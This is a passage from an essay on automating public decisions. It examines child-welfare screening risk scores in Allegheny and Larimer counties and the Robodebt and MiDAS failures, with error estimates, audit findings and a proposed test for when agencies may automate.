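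- Social outcomes are hard to predict at all. COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, had access to 137 inputs and did about as well as a simple formula with two.
- A real chance to contest the score requires explanations and staff to hear complaints, which use up the promised savings.

The other two are unequal error rates between groups and people's tendency to adapt their behavior to the measure. Wang and colleagues found concrete or partial evidence of all seven flaws in all eight systems.

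They also describe an imaginary state, West Dakota, that replaces its minimum driving age with a model of accident risk. Teenagers cannot tell when they will be allowed to drive, and those who are turned away never learn why. More accurate predictions would not solve either problem.

One reply is that human screening teams also rely on stand-ins for abuse and predict imperfectly, and that few families can contest a decision they never hear about. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Digital Versus Human Algorithms*, argue that officials should compare a digital system with the existing process, which runs on imperfect "human algorithms", and need not guarantee that the digital system is perfect.

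Wang and colleagues partly accept this. They allow that a flawed system may be legitimate if no alternative, including switching it off, would fix its flaws without causing other serious harm. The alternatives they suggest include simple models that people can inspect and plain eligibility categories. They also say that their critique applies less strongly when a person uses the score as one factor among several. But they insist that the agency and its developers bear the burden of proof. That is reasonable, because the county has the data and chose to use the system, while the families lack the data and had no say in the decision. Their argument therefore requires agencies to justify such systems but does not rule them out.

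### The officials actually on duty

Human decision-makers are easy to defend if we imagine good ones. In a report for ACUS, the federal body that studies how agencies make decisions, University of Pennsylvania law professor Cary Coglianese lists the ways real officials go wrong. They can be too easily persuaded and can have racial and gender biases they don't notice. The report also covers the problems of deciding in groups, as screening teams do.

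The outcome of a human decision can depend on who makes it. Federal judges once had to follow sentencing guidelines, which Huq describes as a very elementary algorithm. After the Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that the guidelines were no longer binding, differences between judges grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. One study estimated that a defendant assigned to a harsh judge could receive an extra six months. Some studies found that racial disparities also widened. Larimer County's teams change daily, so a family's chance of being investigated may depend partly on which team reviews its report.

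People don't always treat others with more respect than a machine would. Huq describes the indignity of standing before a powerful stranger who airs your flaws and ranks you in a few minutes, perhaps out of dislike. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, a review of Huq in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese adds that eBay offers a fully automated system for settling disputes, and that customers who need it are more likely to return than those who never have a dispute. He thinks people may one day demand a right to a machine's decision. An online marketplace is a weak guide to child protection, where parents cannot choose another agency. But someone who has waited years for a benefit hearing might well prefer a machine.

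Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, say that officials should ask, case by case, whether a human or a digital algorithm will work better. According to Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, algorithms generally outperform people at forecasting and at pursuing "a specified goal", though many people still prefer a human. The qualification about the goal matters because accuracy can only be compared against an agreed outcome, and no single outcome captures both the child's safety and the family's interest in staying together. Solove and Matsumi (2024) accept that more use of algorithms might improve results, but they warn that attention can shift from the moral issues to the automated parts of a decision.

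Comparing algorithms with real officials refutes any claim that people are generally wiser, kinder or more consistent. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that someone with public authority must choose between competing values and answer for the choice.

### What better models would change

Each of the four arguments mixes claims about what software can do with claims that would hold however well it performed.

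| Argument | What weakens as models improve | What does not depend on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Individual justice | The claim that software cannot respond to unexpected facts | The objection to a decision that ignores what the person is alleged to have done |
| Answerability | The claim that software cannot give reasons for a particular case | The need for a person who can bear blame |
| Value conflict | The number of uncertain cases in which the trade-off arises | The need for someone with authority to set the trade-off |
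| Legitimacy | Objections based on poor predictions | The need to contest decisions, and to keep suppliers from making public policy |

The argument from individual justice would weaken the most if a system read the whole file and applied the legal definition to the allegation. Such a system would no longer ignore what the parent is said to have done, and the remaining objection, that it generalizes, also applies to caseworkers.

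Improvements in AI also do not directly lead to better forecasts of people's lives. Language models have become very good at reading and writing, but no model can use a county's database to recover information that nobody recorded. Even if the county could predict perfectly which children would be removed from their homes, it would still have to decide whether a visit would help the child and whether the benefit justified the intrusion.

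An agency that says it keeps people in charge because they are more accurate than algorithms will have no defense left when a trial shows the opposite. The need for someone to blame and the conflict between values are safer reasons to give.

### A test for automating a public decision

Wang and colleagues list features that raise the need for justification. It is greater when a public body decides, when the person has no choice of decision-maker, when the consequences are severe, and when the decision imposes a burden instead of giving an opportunity. Public agencies nearly always meet the conditions about public power and lack of choice, so those do little to separate one agency decision from another. A more useful test looks at the rule and the outcome:

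1. Does a clear rule settle the outcome, using facts that the agency reliably holds? If not, a person should decide.
2. If so, is the outcome favorable to everyone it seriously affects? If it is, the agency may automate it.
3. If the outcome is unfavorable to anyone, can the agency fully undo it before it does serious harm? If it can, the agency may automate it and have a person review it on request. Otherwise a person should decide.

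A clear rule matters because it means lawmakers have already settled the conflict between values. Huq also observes that when the law fixes a closed list of relevant facts, a person's unexpected circumstances will rarely change the result. Requiring reliable facts would have stopped Robodebt, which relied on averaged income. People have little need to demand reasons or assign blame when the outcome is favorable. If an agency can reverse a decision in time, it can answer for the mistake afterwards.

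An agency may automate the renewal of a household's food assistance when complete wage records put its income below the legal limit, because the rule is clear and renewal is favorable to the household. The agency should not automate the recovery of payments made by mistake, because that would turn a favorable decision into a debt.

Stopping the same household's assistance because it failed to return a form is different. The rule may be clear, but the record that the household missed it is less reliable than it looks, since the agency may have lost the form. The agency can restore the payments later but can't undo weeks without enough food. A person should therefore decide whether to stop them. The agency could still automate a reminder and keep paying until someone has checked.

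Child protection screening fails at the first question because the legal definition of abuse or neglect needs interpretation. The answers to the other two questions do not support automating it either. Screening a report in is unfavorable to the parents, and the agency cannot undo an investigator's visit to question their children. Screening it out may please the parents but leave a child in danger, so a low score should not close a report automatically. Where Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of alleged physical abuse, software could open the case once a screener has classified the report, because the screener has already made the important decision.

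Coglianese and Lai could fairly object that this test would keep people in charge of screening even if a trial showed that following the score harmed fewer children. That is true, and the additional harm could be serious. But a county can use a better prediction without always following it. It can give the score to its staff and require a supervisor to review the case when they want to close a high-risk report.

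## Estimating what an unchecked error would do

Staff cost money and make mistakes of their own, so a county that keeps them in charge of screening should know how much safety they add. One way to find out is to suppose that the system develops a fault and estimate the harm it would do before anyone stopped it. Four quantities matter:

total harm = decisions per day × share the fault gets wrong × days until someone stops it × harm per wrong decision.

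If software made all of Allegheny County's daily screening decisions, about 80 in total, and a fault made 5 percent of them wrong, there would be four wrong decisions a day. There would be 56 if someone found the fault after two weeks, and 1,460 if it took a year. An agency can estimate the error rate fairly well by testing before launch, but predicting how long a fault would last is much harder. In Australia and Michigan, the delay in finding faults caused much of the harm.

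### How software errors differ from human ones

Suppose a group of caseworkers each get 5 percent of their cases wrong, for unrelated reasons. In 1,000 cases they will make about 50 mistakes, and rarely more than 65. Now suppose software has a 5 percent chance of containing a fault that spoils all 1,000 cases. The expected number of mistakes is again 50, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000. Real software and real offices both fall between these extremes, since software faults often affect only some cases and caseworkers share training, habits and prejudices. Still, an agency that compares only average error rates will overlook the risk of one very large failure.

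Scattered mistakes are also easier to notice. When two supervisors treat similar families differently, a colleague or a lawyer can ask why. Faulty software gives similar families the same wrong result, so comparing their cases doesn't expose the error. Under full automation, the person affected may be the only one who looks at the case. She has to prove the system wrong, usually without knowing how it works. If she succeeds, the agency may correct her case without fixing the software.

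One advantage of uniform errors is that once an agency admits the fault, it can find the affected cases and reverse them together, which is nearly impossible with scattered human mistakes. Australia did this after more than four years.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency had compared its records with tax records for years before Robodebt. The royal commission into the scheme describes this earlier practice in its overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Each year, staff selected the roughly 20,000 files with the most suspicious differences. An officer checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide details.

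Robodebt kept the comparison and dropped most of the checking:

1. The software compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that the person had reported to the welfare agency.
2. If the figures differed, the agency told the person to go online and explain.
3. If the person did not reply, or confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole financial year.
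4. Wherever the average for a fortnight was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, the software assumed an overpayment and raised a debt. It could add a 10 percent penalty.
5. The agency collected the money by reducing current benefits, taking tax refunds or sending in debt collectors.

The averaging rule in step 3 failed. Suppose a man is out of work for half the year and correctly reports no income, then earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half. His income for the year is A$26,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight on average. The software applies that average to the 13 fortnights he spent on benefits and counts A$1,000 of unreported income in each. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, he gets a bill for A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all, even though he owes nothing.

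Such mistakes do not cancel out over many cases. An article from the University of Wollongong explains the bias with Jensen's inequality, a theorem about calculations that use an average in place of the varying numbers behind it. Benefits stop entirely above a certain income, so averaging the income of a person who alternated between no work and full-time work makes him look entitled to less than he really was.

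The scheme also treated a failure to reply as evidence. In trials in 2015, only about 40 percent of people made contact. Many of the others had left the benefit system years earlier and no longer lived at the address on file. Those who replied had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the agency's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those the online system had dealt with, had debts based on averaging.

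Some people did notice the problems. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The system launched in full in September 2016, sending 20,000 letters a week, and by December the press was reporting many cases of people with demonstrably false debts. The agency paused the system in January 2017. That April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the system complied with the law, and the agency then resumed it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the original proposal for Cabinet.

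Appeals did not stop the scheme either. Tribunal members repeatedly set debts aside because an average could not prove what someone had earned. The department recalculated those people's debts and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level rulings, which made it easier for the department to continue. The scheme ended in November 2019, more than four years after it began and almost three years after its errors became public.

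Beach (2026), the Federal Court judge who approved the final settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. At the old pace of 20,000 files a year, staff would have needed more than 21 years to reach all 433,000 people.

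The government refunded the debts it had collected and canceled the rest. It paid A$112 million under a 2021 settlement. A second settlement, approved in June 2026, requires it to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants and a total cost above A$2.4 billion. That is roughly the sum of the false debts and the two settlements, so most of it seems to be money the government was never owed. Robodebt had been the main part of a package meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

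Money does not cover all the harm. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts, and the settlement includes people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died in this way. On current estimates, the last claimants will be paid in July 2028.

Robodebt is weaker evidence for human decision-makers than it first appears, because the software did what officials wanted. In 2015 the agency also ran a manual version in which staff raised debts under much the same rule, and a person who applies a bad rule gives little protection. The older process protected people because an officer had to find out what someone had actually earned before the agency claimed any money, and that work also limited how many people a mistake could affect. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*, the royal commission called the removal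 of human intervention a key factor in the scheme's failure. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that agencies open their rules and algorithms to independent experts and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency automated accusations of fraud with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost $52 million. The State of Michigan's *Wrongful Unemployment Class Action Settlement Deadlines Approach in Early April* (2023) describes an "auto-adjudication process" that wrongly found claimants to have committed fraud between October 1, 2013 and August 31, 2015.

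MiDAS identified a payment as improper and accused the claimant of fraud, and nobody checked the conclusion before it took effect. The system then automatically added large fines and penalties. The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) acknowledges that the state seized paychecks, tax refunds and other assets to collect the money. The rule that failed let a computer's flag count as a finding of fraud. Fraud involves intent, which payment records alone can't establish.

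Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reports that tens of thousands of people were accused. The automated findings lasted 23 months, but compensation took much longer. Claimants sued in 2015, the state agreed to pay $20 million in October 2022, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. According to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, the settlement covered about 3,000 people, who were to get back more than the state had wrongly claimed from them. The $20 million is a poor measure of the harm because the settlement covered only a small part of those accused. The judge noted that the Michigan Supreme Court had limited whom the lawyers could represent.

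Robodebt and MiDAS can help an agency estimate how long such a fault might last, but not how likely one is, since both are famous because they failed. An agency that assumes it would find and fix a fault within weeks should be able to name who would find it and who could switch the system off.

### When Allegheny's scores were wrong

In Allegheny County, a screening tool scored families, and staff decided how to act on the scores. After the tool went into use, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so it scored some families using false information. Most of the scores that staff saw were still right or nearly right, but some were far too low or too high.

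In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) treated the fault as a natural experiment, an accidental comparison that researchers could not ethically have set up. They recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones staff saw on the screen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017 on which staff had a real choice. At the time, a removal score of 18 or more flagged a report as a "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

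When the screen showed a score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of the reports whose score should have been higher and around 30 percent of the others. If staff had simply followed the tool, reports with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation whether the score was right or wrong. Investigators later accepted more than half of the underscored families for services, compared with 15 percent of the others. For reports that should have had a flag, the investigation rate was about the same however low the displayed score was.

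The results are less reassuring for scores that were too high. Staff screened in 66 percent of all flagged reports and 57 percent of those flagged by mistake. The gap shows some resistance to wrong flags, but these were lower-risk families, so staff should have investigated fewer of them anyway. A later paper with the same main title, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, makes a better comparison, with similar reports that had no flag. Staff were more likely to investigate the wrongly flagged reports, which then led to services less often. There were only 41 such reports, too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern suggests that staff find it harder to resist a wrong score when they need permission to override it.

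De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why screeners did so well with the low scores. The screeners could look up the family's records themselves, and these still contained the correct history. They had also learned the job before the score existed. The study could not test either explanation. If the second is right, this protection against errors may weaken as people who have always worked with a score replace those who learned the job without one.

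Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict from the facts of a case how far its score would be off, so the fault was not random, and neither they nor the county could reproduce it. Families whose scores were too low may therefore have differed from the rest in ways that were obvious from the call. Acceptance for services is also the agency's own judgment, so it is an imperfect check on the agency's earlier decision. The study gives good evidence that staff used other information and did not follow the score blindly, but it cannot show how many children they protected or that staff elsewhere would do the same.

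It also does not show that the screeners noticed the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners might have noticed it if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score. Staff compensated for many wrong scores case by case, while the system kept producing them.

Fogliato and colleagues also estimated what the tool would have done alone if it had screened in the reports with the highest displayed scores, at the same overall rate as staff. It would have screened in 66 percent of reports involving a Black child and 51 percent of the others. Staff screened in 62 and 53 percent. An automatic rule would have widened the racial gap from 9 percentage points to 15.

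### What an automatic rule would do at each score

A rule that acts automatically on a score will make many errors even if the score has no faults. On the Larimer County scale, about 480 of every 1,000 children who score 20 would be removed from home within two years, as would about 140 of every 1,000 who score 15. The table shows what would happen to these 2,000 children under three automatic rules.

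| Automatic rule | Investigated, later removed | Investigated, not removed | Not investigated, later removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate neither score | 0 | 0 | 620 |
| Investigate only a score of 20 | 480 | 520 | 140 |
| Investigate both scores | 620 | 1,380 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 20 to 15 reaches another 140 children who would be removed from their homes, but it also adds 860 other investigations, about six for each of those children. These numbers are only a guide, because some children who stay at home are suffering abuse and the removal rates come from a period when people made the screening decisions.

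Suppose a fault like Allegheny's puts wrong zeros in the database, so that 1,000 children who should score 20 appear as 15. A rule that investigates every child who scores 18 or more would close all 1,000 reports, including those of the 480 who would be removed from their homes. Allegheny's staff investigated 71 percent of the reports that should have had a flag, and a low score on the screen made little difference. At that rate, staff would investigate about 710 of the 1,000.

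When the score was correct, however, the staff would investigate only about 710 of the 1,000 high-scoring children, while the rule would investigate all of them. By this measure, the automatic rule does better unless the fault is present more than 29 percent of the time. Protection against faults would therefore be a weak argument for human screening if every high-scoring child needed an investigation. Many do not, since 520 of the 1,000 would stay at home and some reports give no legal ground for a visit. The case for human screening depends on whether the 290 families the staff leave alone are ones that do not need an investigation.

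The same error rate does far more harm when the automatic action is a removal rather than a visit. At a score of 20, an investigation is worthwhile if missing a child who needs help is at least 1.1 times as bad as a needless visit (520 divided by 480). At a score of 15, it must be at least 6.1 times as bad. Many people would accept both figures for a visit, because an investigator who finds nothing wrong can close the case, although the family will have had a frightening few weeks. An automatic removal at a score of 20 would take 520 of every 1,000 children from homes where they would otherwise have stayed, and returning them later would not undo the separation.

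Automatic removal would also make mistakes hard to detect. Once a child is in foster care, nobody can observe whether she would have been safe at home, so the agency would lack the outcome data it needs to check the model. A fault could then last for years without showing up in the records.

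## Choosing what the model predicts and what its score triggers

A county that leaves screening decisions to its staff still has to decide what the score predicts, which records go into it, and what happens when it is high. Developers often treat these as technical matters. In a footnote to their 2017 report, the developers of the Allegheny tool called their cutoff for selecting inputs "rather arbitrary". Marissa Gerchick and her co-authors quote that footnote in *The Devil is in the Details*, the ACLU's audit of the tool, and point out that the cutoff could have determined whether a parent's mental health diagnosis affected the family's chance of an investigation. They argue that choices like this are policy decisions, even when nobody debates them as policy. They studied the version in use in 2021, using weights the county gave them, but believe that several of the same choices shape the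 later version too.

### Why removal from home is the target

Developers need an outcome that signals serious danger, appears in the agency's records and happens often enough for a model to find a pattern. Removing a child from home meets these criteria. Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) adds that a judge decides each removal and that parents, child and county all have lawyers, which makes the outcome "reasonably independent" of the agency. Grimon and Mills give a similar reason for Colorado, where staff have some discretion over foster care placement, but placement is still one of the firmer signs of serious concern in the agency's data.

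"Reasonably independent" is an overstatement, because a judge rules only on the cases the county brings, and the county can bring only the cases its staff know about. Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) shows that, for reports made between 2010 and 2014, 13 percent of children whose reports staff screened in were removed from home within two years, compared with 5 percent of children whose reports staff closed. Some of that gap reflects good screening, since staff should pick out the children in more danger. Some of it probably reflects the investigation, because an investigator who visits a home can find grounds for removal. The developers dealt with part of the problem by training the model only on screened-in reports, but the county still has no record of what an investigator would have found in the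 other homes.

The removals may also have been unfair. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, cite research by Baron and colleagues that compared children with the same potential for future maltreatment at home. Calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children. A model trained on such records would give higher scores to families whose histories resemble those of the Black families in the data, even when the danger was the same.

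Caseworkers' impressions also get into the records. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed 2,000 cases from Washington State, where caseworkers filled in a risk form and wrote narrative notes. The strongest predictor of a high overall risk rating was the caseworker's rating of the parent's cooperation with the agency. The form and the notes often disagreed. When the notes described an unsafe home, the form recorded no risk in that category 31.5 percent of the time. Some link between cooperation and overall risk is unsurprising, since the same caseworker rated both. But a parent who once argued with an investigator may carry a higher rating for years, and a model cannot distinguish that rating from one based on danger.

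Allegheny's first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again if staff closed the report. The county dropped this prediction in 2018. Repeat reports had turned out to be only loosely connected with serious abuse, and Black children were most overrepresented at the reporting stage. A hostile neighbor could also make the prediction come true by reporting the child again.

Predicting hospital injuries would avoid most of these problems, because neither the agency nor a judge decides whether a child is injured. The county has used hospital records to check its model. Among children with a score of 20, 0.65 percent had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03 percent of children with a score of 1. The difference is large, but even at the highest score such visits are too rare to give a model much to learn from. Counting all injuries would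 supply more cases but would also include many ordinary accidents. Doctors also record maltreatment as a diagnosis far less often than it occurs, and the target would miss neglect that never puts a child in hospital.

A hospital target could also change which children score high. According to Allegheny County DHS, many of the top-scoring children whose reports staff close are older, with long histories and allegations that do not seem like abuse to the screeners. These children face a higher risk of serious injury, including self-harm. Whether they would still score near the top might depend on whether the target counted self-harm or only assaults by adults. The county suggested that they need other help, outside the child protection system. If so, even an accurate prediction of injury would not reliably identify which children need an investigator.

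Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, propose predicting outcomes that draw on a family's strengths. They spent eight months in a Midwestern child welfare agency, attended 55 meetings and concluded that caseworkers and managers have to trust the outcome the model predicts. Their proposal seems better suited to planning services than to screening, where the team must decide whether a child may be in danger now. Removal from the home is probably the most workable target for screening. A county that uses it assumes its past removals are a fair guide to danger, and should tell staff and families so.

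### Whose lives the records cover

*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) summarizes Virginia Eubanks's argument in *Automating Inequality* that tools for predicting child maltreatment oversample the poor. Families who pay for private services have fewer records in a county database.

The ACLU audit measured how unevenly this affects households with and without a Black member. It examined "ever-in" inputs, which record whether anyone on the report has ever been in a given system. In the data behind the Allegheny model, 97 percent of households with a Black member had at least one such flag from public benefits, compared with 80 percent of other households. The figures were 65 and 40 percent for the county jail, and 27 and 9 percent for juvenile probation. The jail flag applies regardless of the charge or whether it led to a conviction.

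Because these flags never expire, a family can do nothing to remove them. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG, 2023), which worked on the analysis with the ACLU, writes that the Justice Department shared the concern about "forever flagging" parents with disabilities. The auditors also found cases whose inputs differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had a behavioral health record. Cases with such a record scored up to three points higher, enough to move a family from 15 to 18 and into the county's high-risk category.

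The county had answered some of this in 2019. It said that receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 percent of families, and that state law requires it to erase unfounded reports after as little as a year and 120 days. The second version of the tool also dropped much of the benefits and behavioral health data, mainly because the data had changed format or become unstable. Contact with public services therefore does not always count against a family, and some records are erased, but neither point helps a parent who spent one night in jail fifteen years ago.

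When the auditors retrained the model without the ever-in inputs, its AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737. Removing the juvenile probation data had the same effect, and removing the behavioral health data made almost no difference. AUC is a coarse measure, so a county should also check whether the simpler model misses more of the children who later suffer serious injuries. If it does not, the case for keeping permanent flags is very weak. But dropping them would leave most of the racial gap in place. Among reports listing five or more people, the tool would have recommended an investigation for 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of others. Removing the ever-in inputs narrowed that gap only from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6.

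Leaving race out of the inputs has similarly limited effects. It ensures that two families with otherwise identical records get the same score, and it prevents the model from adding points simply because Black children entered care more often in the past. But other inputs still vary with race, and Allegheny County acknowledges that criminal history is one of them. Up to the end of 2017, 47 percent of Black children scored between 15 and 20, compared with 39 percent of white children. Dropping race also does not correct a target that reflects past discrimination. A county that leaves race out of the model still has to record it elsewhere so that the results can be checked by race. Allegheny did this check for the second version of its model and found an AUC of 0.744 for Black children and 0.774 for others.

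### Leaving the current allegation to people

Colorado's tool leaves out the current allegation partly because its servers never receive the text. Grimon and Mills write that Larimer County also deliberately kept the model's information narrow, which reminded staff that their own diligence and expertise mattered. If the score were presented as accounting for everything, a busy team would have less reason to listen closely while someone reads the allegation aloud.

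Another argument for basing the score only on a family's history is that people can easily count the same fact twice. Suppose the history puts the chance of removal at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, and a certain kind of allegation triples the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 percent. If the model uses the allegation, the screen already shows 25 percent. A team that then hears the allegation and triples the odds again gets 9 to 9, or 50 percent. If the score uses only the history, the team can add the allegation once.

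Allegheny started with the same policy and abandoned it. The developers had left the allegation out because the model was best at predicting longer-term risk and screeners could assess the allegation themselves. When the county rebuilt the tool in 2018, the screeners asked it to include the allegation, and the county agreed because this gave them more confidence in the score. That was a reasonable motive, since only half of the screeners had said they were confident that the first version could assess risk. But the new score overlaps with what the screeners already know.

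Grimon and Mills think that giving staff an area where they clearly know more than the model "could be essential" for the two to work well together. Larimer's teams made better decisions with the narrow score than with no score, but the trial didn't test a score that included the allegation, so it doesn't show which design is better. Withholding a strong predictor also makes the score less accurate, which could harm a child if staff overlook the missing fact. A county should therefore withhold only facts that staff are certain to see, such as the allegation, which someone reads to the team in every case. The model should still use facts that a team with ten minutes could easily miss, such as a foster placement in another county eight years ago.

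### What a high score sets in motion

Larimer County's tool produces only a score, which triggers no decision. In Allegheny County, the highest and lowest scores set a default decision, and screeners see a label such as "high-risk protocol" instead of the number. Allegheny set its original high-risk threshold in 2016 to catch as many children as possible who were at higher risk of fatal or near-fatal abuse. While the first version of the tool was in use, staff investigated 61 percent of the reports flagged as high-risk, 47 percent of the next-highest group and 31 percent of the low-scoring ones.

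The rule can change even when the model stays the same. In late 2018, the low-risk default applied only if the top score was below 11 and every child was at least 12 years old. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, that initially covered about 4 percent of reports. By 2024 it applied to scores up to 12 and children as young as seven. A report on a low-scoring family whose youngest child was eight had once been left to the screener's judgment, but now it would be closed by default. Widening the rule in this way amounts to deciding how much danger to a young child the county will accept.

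One of the two defaults is also harder to override. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, staff need a supervisor's approval to close a high-risk report but not to investigate a low-risk one. The county has in effect decided that missing an endangered child is worse than investigating a family needlessly. Many people would agree, but the families who get the extra visits might weigh the two errors differently.

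Several studies have evaluated the Allegheny tool together with these rules:

- Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) found that closing decisions may have become slightly less accurate, in that a few more of the screened-out children had another report within 60 days. Most of the change was among children aged four to six. The county had stopped requiring a preliminary visit for that age group around the same time, so the tool may not be to blame.
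- Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) covers the second version. Investigations of children under the high-risk protocol rose substantially. The share of investigated children whom the agency accepted for services fell by 8 percentage points, but it also fell for reports that the tool does not affect.
- Rittenhouse and colleagues compared the gap between Black and white children before and after the tool arrived. The gap in screening fell by 31 percent, or by 48 percent among children with the same score. The change was concentrated among high-risk reports, the ones most likely to fall under the default. Two of the three authors helped build the tool.

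None of these studies can fully separate the default from the score, because Allegheny introduced them together.

*Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) compares families just above and just below the score threshold. The two groups should be much alike, except that the default pushes those above the line toward an investigation. Children just above the line had fewer injuries and more preventive care over the next two months, and their parents were more likely to go to jail. This is good evidence that investigations near the threshold protect some children and also lead to some parents being jailed. It is not evidence for closing cases by default at the low end of the scale, where no investigator visits and a mistake can stay hidden.

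A similar rule might achieve less in Colorado. Grimon and Mills found that when teams could see the score, children who scored 20 but whose reports the teams closed later had only slightly more hospital-recorded harm than the average child in the comparison group. The teams had apparently already found most of the children a mandatory rule would have caught. The estimate is rough because there were few such children, but it suggests that a county should try showing teams the score alone before adding a default.

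A default also depends on when staff run the score. In late 2017, Allegheny's screeners were short-staffed and began sorting calls into piles by how serious they sounded. They left the "not serious" pile for later, and a week or two afterwards some of those reports turned out to have high scores. Front-line managers had not reported the change, and the county says it was lucky to notice. The county now tracks the time between each call and its first score.

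### Who sees the score, and whose score it is

Allegheny, like the Colorado counties, keeps the score from investigators, and the courts do not see it either. One reason is to protect families from stigma, since an investigator who arrives expecting a "20" may read an untidy kitchen as neglect. Another is that if investigators knew the score and removed more high-scoring children because of it, the removals would make the model look accurate, and the next version would be trained on them. Keeping the score from investigators weakens this feedback loop but cannot break it, because a high score still makes an investigation more likely, and most removals follow an investigation.

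The separation has a drawback. In 2019 the county complained that too many high-risk cases did not get services or the right priority after screening. It considered letting managers use the score to set response times, or supervisors use it to check investigations, but it also recognized the danger of "reinforcing our own system behavior". According to Allegheny County DHS (2024), investigators still do not see the score. Investigators may still learn a score that is withheld from them. Larimer's investigators could in theory have read the team's notes or sat in on the discussion, although Grimon and Mills heard of no case where that happened.

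Larimer's screen lists every child's score but displays the highest most prominently, and that score counts as the household's. Allegheny's screeners see only the highest number or a label. The ACLU audit describes a hypothetical family with three children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. The whole family falls under the high-risk protocol because of the teenager's score, even though the report was about the five-year-old.

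Taking the highest score among siblings also makes high scores more common among households than among individual children, especially in large families. About 15 percent of children score between 18 and 20. If siblings' scores were unrelated, the chance that at least one child scored in that range would be 39 percent (1 − 0.85³) in a family with three children and 56 percent in a family with five. Siblings usually have similar scores, so the real increase is smaller. The auditors calculated that the county's protocol would label 33 percent of Black households high risk, compared with 20 percent of others. Family size does not explain the difference, since Black households also scored higher than other households of the same size.

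There is a case for showing the highest score, because an investigator visits the home and the county already had a policy of assessing every child on a report before it adopted the tool. The developers also called the choice of which child to label as the alleged victim "somewhat arbitrary", so a display that showed only that child's score could hide a sibling in greater danger. Showing each child's score and age, and marking the child the caller was worried about, would avoid both problems. The county should also test the tool in the form that staff use. The developers reported accuracy child by child, and the auditors found that some measures looked worse when they tested households.

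### Asking for reasons only from those who disagree

Under Allegheny's high-risk default, a supervisor must justify her decision in writing if she closes the report, but not if she accepts the default and investigates. A supervisor who is almost evenly split, with twenty more reports waiting, will sometimes accept the default only because it is easier and safer for her. Agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing takes several minutes and leaves a document with her name on it that could be held against her if the child is later hurt.

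The county intended something like this. It calls the defaults "nudges", and in 2019 it judged them by how often staff agreed with the model. It found "only minimal additional concurrence" and considered a stronger approach. Some screeners interviewed in 2022 felt pushed to follow the tool, and some were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing, according to a summary by Allegheny County DHS.

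The rule's effect is uncertain. Under the first version, supervisors closed nearly four in ten flagged reports, so it clearly did not dictate their decisions. Investigations later rose under the high-risk protocol, which suggests a stronger effect, but the county changed the model at the same time. The one-sided records are a clearer problem. The county can read why a supervisor rejected the default, but nobody can tell whether a supervisor who accepted it thought about the case. The county's plan to give screeners feedback has the same gap, because it covers only cases where they override the tool.

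A fairer rule would require staff to write one sentence whether they agree with the score or override it, naming a fact that the score does not already reflect. At two minutes per sentence, 80 decisions a day would add less than three hours of staff time across the office. If that is too much, the county could ask for reasons for every override and for a random sample of agreements.

### Who should make these choices

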